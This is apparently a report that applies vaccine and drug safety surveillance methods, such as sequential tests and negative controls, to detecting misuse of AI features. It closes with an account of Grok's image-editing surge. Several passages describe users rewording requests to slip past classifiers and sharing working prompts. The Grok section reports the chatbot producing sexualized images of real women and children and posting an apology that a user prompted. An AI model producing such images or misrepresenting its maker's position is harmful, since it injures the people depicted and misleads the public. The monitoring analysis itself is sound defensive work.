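The Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, from January 2018. Every month, researchers compared the number of cases of ten conditions among recipients with the number expected based on people who had received an older shingles vaccine. At the second check, they found 3 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system damages nerve cells, compared with 0.6 expected. The estimated risk was more than five times the risk with the older vaccine, which set off the alarm. By the end of 2019, after 647,833 doses, there were 6 cases compared with 4.8 expected, and the estimate had fallen to 1.24 times (Nelson, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, 2023, *Active Postlicensure Safety Surveillance for Recombinant Zoster Vaccine*).

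*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* uses this episode to illustrate early-user bias, which arises because the first people to receive a vaccine tend to be at higher risk than later recipients. Nelson and colleagues attribute the episode more to the small number of cases. They had set fairly low thresholds for the first checks to catch real problems quickly, and accepted that a few early cases could cause a false alarm. Doctors who read the medical records also found that 3 of the 6 patients had symptoms before they were vaccinated.

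But the alarm prompted a study of 3.7 million doses given to Americans aged 65 and over, which found about 3 extra cases per million doses. The FDA (2021) then required a warning on the label but noted that the evidence did not establish a cause. *Cutaneous Events After Recombinant Zoster Vaccination and Shoulder Injury*, a review from October 2026, still describes the question as open. At 3 per million, the original project would have seen only about two extra cases in two years, too few to distinguish from chance. The larger study also found the extra risk only after the first dose. Most recipients in early 2018 were getting their first dose, so some of the later decline may have come from the growing share of second doses.

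A photo editor's first users are also unusual, because some will be enthusiasts who want to find out what it refuses to do. Suppose this group misuses the editor 10 times per 10,000 requests and everyone else does so once. If the enthusiasts send 40% of requests in the first week and 5% two months later, the overall rate falls from 4.6 to 1.5 per 10,000, though neither group has changed its behavior. The company still can't dismiss the alarm, because the first week's misuse has victims. But it would be wrong to treat 4.6 as a forecast or to credit a new safeguard with the decline.

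Early users can also bias the misuse rate downward. If the company gives the editor first to professional photographers who pay for it, the early rate will probably be low, and staff may relax just before the general public gets access.

One remedy is to compare the same people at different times. In the larger Shingrix study, researchers compared the six weeks after each person's vaccination with later months for the same person. The company could compare existing accounts before and after they gained access to the editor. Accounts that people open to use the editor have no earlier record to compare, so the company should report their misuse separately.

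### Changes in recording

The Vaccine Safety Datalink first tried sequential monitoring on old records, replaying them week by week as if the data were just arriving. As a test, the researchers used the known finding that children had more seizures after the older "whole-cell" whooping cough vaccine than after the "acellular" vaccine that replaced it. Davis (2013) recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that the replay showed the opposite. Health plans had probably become better at collecting data over the same years, so recorded seizures rose as the new vaccine came in. The expected result appeared only when the researchers controlled for this trend.

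Something similar happened on a larger scale with reports of child sexual abuse material. American companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) on a form with a checkbox for "Generative AI". Reports linked to AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, and HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* attributed the rise to growing misuse. But about 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning its AI training data for copies of known images. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had also deliberately set a loose matching threshold, so many of the files may not have shown abuse.

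NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 1.5 million reports linked to AI for 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing that investigators could act on. The rest included over 7,000 reports of users who made or possessed AI-generated abuse material and over 30,000 of users who tried to make it from uploaded images and text prompts. The misuse was serious, but the total was almost useless for judging how fast it had grown. A change in the law can also make report counts a poor measure of growth in misuse. Reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms to NCMEC rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after Congress expanded the platforms' duty to report it.

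Several changes can raise report counts at the same time around a launch. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, far more than a year earlier. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* quotes a spokesperson who gave three reasons: the company had expanded its capacity to review reports, more of its products accepted image uploads, and more people were using them. Only the second reason concerns a new feature, and the published total doesn't show how much of the rise it explains.

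Seasonal patterns can also mislead. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* lists seasonality among the weaknesses of comparing a vaccine's recipients with earlier patients. If the photo editor came out in the first week of the school year, the company would need to know how many bullying complaints it usually receives that week.

The company can avoid some of this confusion by keeping a dated list of every change to its classifiers, forms and review rules, and by making no changes to them on launch day. It should also break down any sudden rise by source. In the NCMEC case, a count by company would have shown that Amazon accounted for most of the increase, and someone could have asked Amazon what its reports meant.

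### Publicity

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The national center for adverse reactions received about 6 reports a month on the drug before any news coverage, and about 79 a month while television news was running stories about patients who felt worse. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, and reports of dizziness, which they didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7 (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020, *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*). MacKrill and colleagues think the coverage made patients expect side effects and watch for them, so some of the new reports may describe symptoms that patients would otherwise have ignored or blamed on something else.

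Medical records are more robust than voluntary reports, but publicity affects them too. On March 11, 2021, Norway suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after news of rare and sometimes fatal blood clots. *Utilization of health care services before and after media attention* (Larsen, Grøsland and colleagues, 2021) followed almost 100,000 health care workers who had recently received it. In the week after the suspension, their visits to primary care rose by 66%, while a matched group of unvaccinated colleagues showed no increase. Hospital admissions rose in the second week. Cleaners reacted more strongly than physicians, so the same news can distort comparisons between groups.

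Reports that follow a news story can be real, so discarding them because of their timing would be a mistake. Publicity helped Norwegian doctors find several cases of clotting and four deaths among vaccinated health workers after March 11, and the country eventually dropped the vaccine.

Publicity about a photo editor can increase both reporting and misuse. A story about doctored pictures at one school may prompt victims elsewhere to complain, but readers also learn from it what the editor can do, and some of them will try it. The company can partly separate these effects by checking when each picture was made. Suppose it receives 40 complaints in the week after the story and traces all of them to requests in its logs. If 30 of the pictures were made before the story, most of the rise comes from reporting, and the company had been missing cases. If 30 were made after it, misuse has probably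 increased. The daily random sample of requests provides a further check, but it will include requests from journalists and curious readers testing the editor on themselves, which reviewers may not be able to tell from abuse.

A new reporting channel often opens during a public debate, which makes the effect of each on the number of reports harder to assess. When Italy made more childhood vaccines compulsory in 2017, reports of side effects rose nationally from 7.9 to 11.1 per 100,000 inhabitants. *Did the New Italian Law on Mandatory Vaccines Affect Adverse Event Following* notes that parliament was debating the law just as a new online reporting system became fully active, and that more children were getting vaccinated. An AI company that adds a "report this image" button in response to bad press will have the same difficulty.

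### Late and revised data

Missing data usually hide a surge. Insurance claims and hospital records take time to reach a database, so recent weeks always look safer than they were. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes a common rule of waiting until the data for a period are at least 90% complete before analyzing them. In the Shingrix study, researchers waited 12 weeks after each vaccination, although they were looking only for illnesses that began within six weeks. During the pandemic, when such a wait was unacceptable, some researchers used past delays to estimate how many cases had yet to arrive.

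The photo editor's reviewers also need time to confirm cases. In the last section's example, MaxSPRT raised the alarm on day three, after daily counts of 3, 5 and 6 cases. Suppose reviewers confirm 40% of a day's cases by that evening, 65% a day later, 80% after two days and 90% after three. On the third evening, they have confirmed only about 8 of the 14 cases. With 6 cases expected, the test statistic is 0.3, far below the limit of 3.63.

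The company can correct for this by reducing the expected count in the same proportion. If it expects 2 cases a day and knows the usual delays, it should expect to have confirmed 3.7 by the third evening, not 6. The statistic is then 1.9. With 6 more cases on day four, the statistic reaches 3.7 and triggers the alarm, a day later than with instant review. Without the correction, the alarm would come on day six. Waiting until each day's data is 90% complete would delay it by three days.

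This correction works only if delays stay the same, but a launch can lengthen them. If flags double and the review team stays the same size, a backlog builds up and a smaller share of cases is confirmed each evening. The company would then expect too many confirmed cases and could miss a surge because it had overwhelmed the reviewers. The company should track the size and age of the review queue along with the count.

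Revisions cause the opposite problem, because a case that set off an alarm may later turn out not to be misuse. A user may appeal and show that the person in the picture is herself. Ordinary sequential tests assume that past data never change. In Silva and Maro's example, the alarm goes off only if all 4 cases fall in the weeks just after vaccination, which would happen by chance 1.2% of the time. If one case turns out to belong to a later week, only 3 of the 4 cases fell in those weeks, which would happen by chance 11% of the time.

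Their solution is to decide in advance how many cases might be wrong and raise the threshold accordingly. In simulations of counts like the photo editor's, with a 5% limit on false alarms, one mistaken case raised the actual false-alarm rate to 8.5% and three raised it to 17%. Allowing for the right number of mistakes brought the rate back to about 5%. This also delayed detection. With an allowance for three errors, the test needed about 23 cases on average to detect a doubling, compared with 16 without one. At 4 cases a day, that is almost two more days. Even an allowance for one error would have postponed the photo editor's alarm, because the count on day three was exactly the 14 cases needed to trigger it.

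Silva and Maro suggest choosing the allowance by repeatedly extracting the data for the same period and recording how much the data change. A company can do this with its own logs before the launch.

### Measuring bias with negative controls

The remedies so far work only if someone has thought of the problem. Schuemie and colleagues argue that researchers are bad at this and tend to underestimate the bias in studies they designed themselves. They propose measuring that bias with negative controls, which are outcomes the product can't plausibly cause. For example, if a study finds that a flu vaccine raises the risk of a bruised toe, something is wrong with the study.

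They tested the idea on American health records of vaccination against H1N1 flu in 2009 and 2010. The method, called empirical calibration, works as follows:

1. Choose a large set of negative controls, typically 50 to 100. The researchers used 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C, that resembled suspected vaccine reactions in frequency and severity.
2. Analyze each one exactly as if it were a suspected side effect. The true risk ratio is 1, so any departure from 1 is either chance or bias.
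3. Take the logarithms of the ratios and estimate the average bias, μ, and how much the bias varies from one outcome to another, σ. The calculation allows for the random error in each estimate, so that noise in small samples doesn't count as bias.
4. Compare the outcome of interest with this distribution of biases instead of with zero.

If the estimated ratio is RR and the standard error of its logarithm is s, the calibrated test statistic is:

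z = (ln RR − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

Suppose reviewers confirm 25 cases of misuse where the company expected 12.5. The rate has doubled, which is an increase of 0.693 on the log scale, with a standard error of about 0.2 (1/√25). Without calibration, z is 0.693 / 0.2, or 3.5, which chance would produce about once in 4,000 launches. But suppose negative controls show an average bias of 0.2, equivalent to a false increase of 22%, with a spread of 0.4. Then z is (0.693 − 0.2) / √(0.16 + 0.04), or about 1.1. An increase that large would appear in roughly one launch in seven without any real change in misuse.

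More data would hardly help. Even with a million cases and no random error, a doubling would give a z of only 1.2, because the spread of 0.4 would remain. The company would need a comparison that gives less erratic results on the negative controls.

For repeated checks, Schuemie and colleagues build the bias into the simulation that sets the MaxSPRT limit. In each simulated run, they draw a random bias from the estimated distribution and multiply the expected count by it before generating cases. The extra variation raises the limit, which they recalculate at every check as the negative controls accumulate data.

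They then calibrated each negative control using the others and counted how many set off an alarm in at least one of nine monthly checks. About 5% should have set off an alarm.

| Correction | Compared with the previous year's patients | Compared with the same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Repeated checks only (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Bias only (calibration) | 10.8% | 5.4% |
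| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year's patients, correcting for bias helped more than correcting for repeated checks. A company that takes its background rate from the weeks before a launch may therefore still get false alarms, even if it uses a sequential test. The researchers had already adjusted for age and sex, and say they wouldn't have guessed how much bias was left. The comparison of people with themselves had little bias to correct, but the researchers needed the negative controls to find that out.

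In simulations with bias, calibration often caused the test to miss more real effects. The H1N1 study couldn't measure how many, because it included no side effects known to be real. Calibration also assumes that the bias for the outcome of interest resembles the bias for the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all.

### Negative controls for a photo editor

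A good control for the photo editor would pass through the same classifiers, reviewers and complaint forms as misuse of the editor, but the launch would have no way to change it. These are some candidates:

| Possible control | What a rise would suggest | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for phishing emails from accounts older than the launch | Stricter reviewers or a changed text classifier | The company updated the text model on the same day |
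| Complaints about impersonation with the voice feature | Publicity or an easier complaint form | Scammers combine fake voices with edited pictures |
| Misuse of all kinds in countries without the editor | A seasonal or worldwide trend | Many people there gain access anyway |
| Misuse by business customers who haven't enabled the editor | A change in review or recording | Their staff use it through personal accounts |

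Written harassment would be a poor negative control because some people who used to send insults may switch to pictures, so the launch could reduce it. Phishing across all accounts would also be doubtful, because the editor may attract new users who then commit fraud with the assistant's other features. Calibration would wrongly subtract that increase as bias, even though it would be a real effect of the launch.

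A handful of controls can reveal a problem but can't measure its spread. The 1,000 pairs of features and harms in the earlier example would provide many more candidates. The company could also run the same analysis on false launch dates, such as 50 earlier weeks in which it released nothing important. The "effects" it finds would show how far its counts drift on their own. They wouldn't show the bias that comes with a launch, such as bias caused by publicity, so the company would need both kinds of control.

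### Many flags from one account

The example in the last section counted each account once because the tests assume independent cases. Counting 14 flags from one account as 14 cases would greatly exaggerate the evidence. If the company expects 6 independent cases, it will see 14 or more by chance only 0.4% of the time. But if people who misuse the editor typically make seven pictures each, 6 expected pictures amount to fewer than one expected person, and 14 pictures amount to two people. Two or more such people would appear by chance 21% of the time.

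A company should track requests as well as accounts, since 14 pictures from one account may have 14 victims. If requests rise but accounts don't, a few heavy abusers are probably responsible, and the company can act against them without restricting everyone else. If both rise, the weakness is more likely to be in the editor itself or to be widely known.

Published totals rarely allow this distinction. OpenAI's 75,027 reports to NCMEC covered 74,559 pieces of content. The company explains that one report can include several pieces, that several reports can concern one user, and that it may report the same piece more than once, so the similar totals don't show that each report covered one piece.

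Accounts aren't perfectly independent either. One person may hold several, and one business account may serve thousands of people. When somebody posts a working prompt on a forum, fifty people may copy it the same evening. That surge is real, but such bursts make daily counts more variable than the Poisson distribution allows. The company can check for this in its records from before the launch. If the average was 2 cases a day, the variance should also have been about 2. If the variance was 6, a rough correction is to divide the MaxSPRT statistic by 3, the ratio of variance to mean, which would reduce the photo editor's 3.9 on day three to 1.3. A simpler check is to remove the largest account, or the most active reporter, and see whether the count still triggers the alarm.

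### When misusers respond

People who misuse a feature react when a company blocks a request or bans an account. They may open another account, word the request differently or move to another product. This is the most important difference from ordinary drug safety, where side effects don't change because a regulator is looking for them. Researchers who monitor drug abuse, however, know the problem well. In a statement in OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, attorneys general say more generally that "the threat evolves constantly, and static solutions are insufficient."

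A countermeasure can reduce the number of flagged misuses without reducing the harm. Suppose the photo editor's company has 1,000 misuses a day and its classifier catches 900. The company blocks the most common kind of request, people reword theirs, and the classifier now catches only 450 of the same 1,000. True flags have halved, so on a chart the measure would appear to have worked. A CUSUM chart would not raise an alarm, because it detects only increases. Negative controls would help little, since the people whose activity they measure have no reason to react to the new safeguard.

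Random sampling is the best way to detect misuse that has been reworded so that the classifier misses it. The company's daily sample includes about 9,500 requests that the classifier didn't flag. Before the wording changed, about one of these was misuse. Afterwards about five would be, raising the weekly count from about 7 to 37. That increase is large enough to notice if whoever judges the sample can recognize the new wording. If the company uses the same model to flag requests and to label the sample, the model may miss the misuse both times. People should judge part of the sample, especially after a countermeasure.

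Comparing several indicators is also more reliable than relying on one. If flags fall but misuse in the sample doesn't, people have probably changed their wording. If bans rise while the amount of misuse holds steady, banned users may be coming back. If misuse of the editor falls and misuse of the older image generator rises, the company has moved the problem from one product to the other. The company should choose these comparisons before it acts, so nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

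People can also inflate the count by flooding the complaint form, perhaps to get a feature withdrawn, have a rival's account banned or bury genuine complaints. Amazon's reports show how easily a channel can be swamped, even without malice. Its AI division sent NCMEC an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and over 2,000 a day in early 2025. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the file nor its digital fingerprint.

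A company can count complainants as well as complaints, and first review the complaints that have enough detail to trace a request. It can also have staff read a random sample of the queue, which would show within hours what share is genuine. Stricter rules for filing a complaint are riskier, because requiring an account or a link to the original request will keep out many false complaints but also some genuine ones, such as one from a student who has only a screenshot of a doctored picture.

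The company's own data can't show what people do after they leave for a competitor's product. To find out, it needs outside reports, such as tips from other platforms, counts by independent researchers and figures from victims' hotlines. If misuse of the photo editor falls by half in a week because people switched to other tools, a hotline that takes complaints about every company's tools might record no change.

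## How well drug and vaccine surveillance has worked

The record of vaccine and drug surveillance gives some idea of how well the same methods might work for an AI developer. One of the best-known successes of these methods began with a few voluntary reports.

### RotaShield

RotaShield was the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. The FDA licensed it on August 31, 1998. In trials of this and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control groups. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label mentioned the condition and officials asked doctors to report any cases.

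By June 2, 1999, VAERS had received 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with 4 after all other vaccines in the previous eight years. The number reached 15 by July 6, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. On July 16, CDC recommended postponing use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer stopped distributing it. The manufacturer withdrew it on October 15 (FDA, 1999).

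Those 15 reports were no more than chance would produce. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* gives a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year and an estimate of 1.5 million doses given by June 1. At that rate, about 15 infants should have fallen ill by coincidence in the week after a dose (1,500,000 × 0.00051 / 52). VAERS had 11 such cases from those doses, so simply comparing observed with expected cases would not have revealed a problem.

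CDC acted anyway, because it knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Doctors may be more likely to report an illness that starts soon after a vaccination, so this pattern was weaker evidence than it looked. In early data from a California health plan, the estimated risk in that week was 5.7 times the usual, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota showed a similar rate of illness. None of this was conclusive, but the three sources were consistent. A pause would also do little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and CDC expected better data before then.

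Larger studies confirmed the suspicion. Three to seven days after their first dose, infants were 30 to 37 times as likely to develop intussusception as unvaccinated infants. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, so CDC had probably seen only a small share of the cases when it acted.

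The withdrawal was reasonable for American infants but may have harmed children elsewhere. Rotavirus was killing 20 to 40 children a year in the United States and an estimated 600,000 worldwide. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* acknowledged that the decision might not suit countries where the disease was a greater burden. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, new vaccines took another eight years of research to reach the market.

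### Whether health records would have shown it sooner

Lieu and colleagues later ran MaxSPRT on old health-plan records as if the data were arriving week by week. The test would have raised an alarm in May 1999, in the 16th week of surveillance. That was about two months before the suspension, but around the time staff began to notice the VAERS reports. The main benefit would have been knowing how many infants had been vaccinated, so CDC would not have had to guess how many cases had gone unreported.

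*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) reports that an earlier replay with Wald's original test detected the problem after only 2,589 doses. This early detection was probably partly luck, because at the risk found in the larger studies, that many doses would cause at most about half a case.

Hindsight helped these replays less than the myocarditis one, because intussusception was already on RotaShield's label and a real monitoring team would probably have monitored for it. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replayed national records and got alarms for myocarditis and anaphylaxis before regulators had acted on either.

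### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, the CDC and FDA (2021) recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Out of more than 6.8 million doses given, they had received six reports of a rare and severe blood clot in the brain combined with a low platelet count. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

The agencies cited no statistical threshold for the pause. They paused partly to have time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. The pause ended after ten days, on April 23, and the vaccine returned with a warning about the clots. That warning may not have reached everyone. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a survey in which about a fifth of the 30 people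 who got the vaccine after the pause said they had received no information about the risk.

Critics feared that the pause would damage confidence in all COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccinations did slow down around that time. Advisory Board (2021) reported that average daily vaccinations fell in one week by more than 30% in Georgia and South Carolina and by about 25% in Texas, though they were still rising in California and several other states. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* estimated how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause and concluded that the pause had significantly reduced the number. That conclusion depends on how accurately the model predicts what would have happened without the pause.

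Surveys mostly found no such damage. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) describes interviews with 1,143 unvaccinated people before the pause and again a few days after it began. Their attitudes were stable or slightly more favorable. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* also found no effect on people's intentions. It attributed the slowdown to the fact that most people who were enthusiastic about the vaccine had already been vaccinated.

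Salmon and colleagues had a larger sample, of 56,193 unvaccinated people. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. This seems to suggest that the pause didn't increase hesitancy, but willing people leave the group when they get vaccinated, so the hesitant share can rise even if nobody changes their mind. The trend was also less reassuring among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, whose hesitancy had been falling before the pause but rose during it, then leveled off.

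The surveys and the vaccination counts could both be accurate, because people may have kept their opinion of vaccines while appointments for this one disappeared. The blog Absolutely Maybe notes that the pause also coincided with safety concerns at a Baltimore factory and a general plateau in vaccinations. On balance, the evidence suggests a limited and perhaps temporary loss, but nobody has convincingly separated it from everything else happening that month.

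### What routine monitoring found

RotaShield and the rofecoxib affair, described below, helped persuade American agencies to monitor health records continuously. The Vaccine Safety Datalink made this routine in 2005, and one of the first products it monitored was Menactra, the new meningitis vaccine from the earlier example. By that summer, VAERS had received four reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome among Menactra recipients, and officials issued national alerts. The Datalink found no sign of an increased risk, and Davis credits this quick reassurance with allowing vaccinations to continue.

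After 106 weeks and 119,972 doses, the Datalink still had no cases of the syndrome within six weeks of vaccination, but this was weaker reassurance than it sounds. At the background rate that Lieu and colleagues used, 1.4 cases per 100,000 people a year, only 0.19 cases would have been expected. Even if the vaccine had made the syndrome ten times as common, there would have been about a 15% chance of seeing no cases. Davis acknowledges that a firm answer needed a much larger study, and by September 2006 the VAERS reports did suggest a small increase in risk.

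Similarly, if an AI company's photo editor has had no confirmed cases of a rare misuse in its first week, staff should not tell anyone it is safe until they have calculated how many cases they would have expected.

The monitoring also found a real problem with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Seizures were about twice as likely in children who received it as in children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (ratio 1.98, interval 1.43 to 2.73). Almost all the seizures were caused by fever, and the risk peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Klein and colleagues published the full study in 2010, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* dates the finding to 2005, but that was the year the FDA licensed the vaccine.

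Officials kept the combined vaccine available but recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless parents preferred the combination. This decision was easier than the one on RotaShield because the separate injections already existed and protected children against the same four diseases.

Few of the alarms were real problems, however. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of the Datalink's monitoring of five vaccines, with five to seven outcomes for each. Of the ten signals, one led to a change in national policy and the other nine turned out to be spurious. If each of the 25 to 35 tests had carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, chance alone should have produced only one or two.

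Some of the nine false signals came from problems described in the last section, such as changes in how doctors recorded illnesses and poorly estimated background rates. Others came from miscoded diagnoses and unsuitable comparison groups. The team fixed some of these causes but considered others unavoidable. It investigated all nine signals internally, so none led to a public scare or a suspended vaccine. If an AI company's alarms had the same record and it automatically withdrew a feature after each one, nine out of ten withdrawals would be mistakes.

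### Slower results for drugs

In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), Brown and colleagues tested whether MaxSPRT would also work for drugs. They replayed six years of records from nine health plans with about eight million members. They chose five drugs with a known side effect, including three painkillers and a cholesterol drug, and used two allergy drugs as negative controls. The test detected four of the five known harms and raised no alarm for the controls.

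That is a good result, but two controls are too few to show that false alarms are rare. At the 18% false-alarm rate that Schuemie and colleagues found for MaxSPRT without calibration, a test of two controls would still produce no false alarms about two-thirds of the time.

The alarms also took 13 to 39 months. The photo editor's alarm took only three days because misuse more than doubled right after the launch. The number of patients taking a new drug grows more gradually, and many harms that drugs cause, such as heart attacks, are also common in people not taking the drug. A modest increase is therefore hard to distinguish from the usual rate until thousands of people have taken the drug for some time.

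The painkillers that Brown and colleagues tested included rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. The company withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Davis notes that some people have argued that this risk was visible up to four years earlier, and thousands of patients received prescriptions in the meantime.

The dispute centers on a trial published in 2000, in which patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, but critics thought rofecoxib was the more likely cause of the difference. A later trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, which couldn't have protected the heart, and the result led to the drug's withdrawal.

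How much anyone could have known in 2000 therefore depends on the standard of proof. The signal was already serious, and CDC had suspended RotaShield a year earlier on arguably weaker evidence. But nobody had yet ruled out Merck's explanation, and rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, a real advantage for some patients. A company can act on such a signal without withdrawing the product. Merck and the FDA could have warned patients with heart disease earlier and more forcefully while someone ran the placebo trial.

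Routine monitoring might have added pressure to act. Rofecoxib went on sale in 1999, so an alarm after 39 months would have come about two years before the withdrawal. Voluntary reports were less likely to help, since doctors seldom suspect a painkiller when an older patient has a heart attack. But an alarm based on a comparison with naproxen would have been open to the same objection as the trial. Similarly, if the photo editor's company compared the editor with its older image generator just after tightening the generator's safeguards, the editor could look worse only because the generator had improved.

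### When rapid surveillance works

Rapid monitoring of health records is still mostly a method for vaccines. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 review by researchers at Pfizer, covered 18 studies published between 2018 and mid-2024, all but one from the United States. More than 80% of the studies tested their data weekly or monthly. Two thirds aimed only to detect signals and did not report a more rigorous follow-up study. Many of the Datalink's signals were false, so follow-up is needed to tell whether a signal is real.

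All 18 studies concerned vaccines. This is partly because the reviewers searched for vaccine studies, so it doesn't prove that the method fails for drugs. In *Epidemiological surveillance of drug safety using cumulative sequential analysis*, Aakjær, De Bruin and Andersen (2024) showed that such a system is feasible for drugs, but found only 11 studies that had analyzed data sequentially.

The Pfizer review gives two reasons why the method suits vaccines better than drugs. A vaccination is a single event, and any harms usually appear within days or weeks, so researchers know when to look for them. A patient may take a drug for years, however, and kidney damage or cancer may take just as long to appear. Health authorities also recommend vaccines to large healthy populations, so millions of people may receive a new one within months.

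Some vaccine harms are too rare to find this way. CDC attributes the success with RotaShield partly to how often the harm occurred, about 1 case per 10,000 doses. The old oral polio vaccine caused paralysis about once in a million doses, and the Datalink would have needed many years to detect that.

The choice of outcome also matters. For Menactra, Lieu and colleagues chose outcomes that were serious, clearly defined, plausible and already present in voluntary reports. They avoided vague symptoms such as dizziness, which had caused false signals in earlier trials of the system. For the photo editor, "sexual image of a real person" is a much better outcome to monitor than "offensive content", because reviewers will disagree less about what counts and are less likely to change their standards after a launch.

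Many AI features meet the conditions at least as well as a vaccine does, but the fit depends on the kind of misuse:

| Feature and misuse | Length of use | When the misuse becomes visible | Number of users | Suitability for rapid monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editor: sexual images of real people | One request | Immediately, in the logs | Millions | Good |
| Voice cloning: fraudulent phone calls | A few requests | The recording immediately, the fraud days or weeks later | Millions | Good for suspicious recordings, poor for completed frauds |
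| Web-browsing agent: collecting information to stalk someone | Minutes to days | Sometimes only when staff look at several tasks together | Many | Moderate |
| Long-term memory: romance scams | Weeks or months | Often after the victim has lost money | Many | Poor |
| Specialist biology tool: weapons development | Months | Possibly never | Few | Very poor |

Conditions in the first row are nearly ideal because each request has an exact time and a classifier can judge it within seconds. In the last row, a single case could be catastrophic, so the company can't wait for a count to rise. It has to decide in advance who may use the tool, and it needs people to review individual cases.

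Even for the photo editor, the company would count attempts at misuse rather than the harm that follows, whereas the Datalink tracks each person from vaccination to hospital. If the misuse rate doubles, a sequential test may detect it within days, but the company still won't know whether the pictures stayed on one user's phone or spread through a school.

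## The Grok image-editing surge of December 2025 and January 2026

The closest real counterpart to the invented photo editor is the image editing in Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI also owns the social network X, where people can address Grok under any public post and get a public reply. Pictures that Grok makes there are public immediately, so outsiders could count much of the misuse.

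### From the edit button to the restrictions

The feature has no single launch date. X's mobile app had let users edit pictures in posts since at least April 2025, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025), and a button on the website followed around Christmas. Users could edit other people's pictures as well as their own. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) noted that the feature was on by default, with no way to opt out. On December 24, one user warned that anyone could now alter a family photo.

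Use rose sharply a week later. On December 31 Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a rocket with an undressed woman's body on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that Grok posted over 4.4 million images between then and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to undress women and children. A company that monitored use closely for only the first week after the button appeared would have stopped just as the surge began.

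On January 2, Reuters journalists counted 102 requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). French ministers reported X to prosecutors, and India gave the company 72 hours to explain what it was doing. Grok's account posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot writes the posts on that account, so this can't be taken as an admission by xAI. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Grok had produced a similar apology because a user asked for one. Ars Technica found no acknowledgement from xAI, X's safety team or Musk.

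In its first statement, on January 3, the safety team said that X removes illegal content and can suspend the users who prompt for it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) found no mention of a change to Grok in the statement. Musk also wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it.

X then let only paying users make images with Grok. Conger and colleagues date this change to January 8, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found it in force on January 9. The number of images fell considerably, though the separate Grok app still made them for free. On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually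 explicit image generation in Grok* that X would also block users from generating such images with Grok on X wherever they were illegal. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) found that non-paying users could still alter pictures with the edit button.

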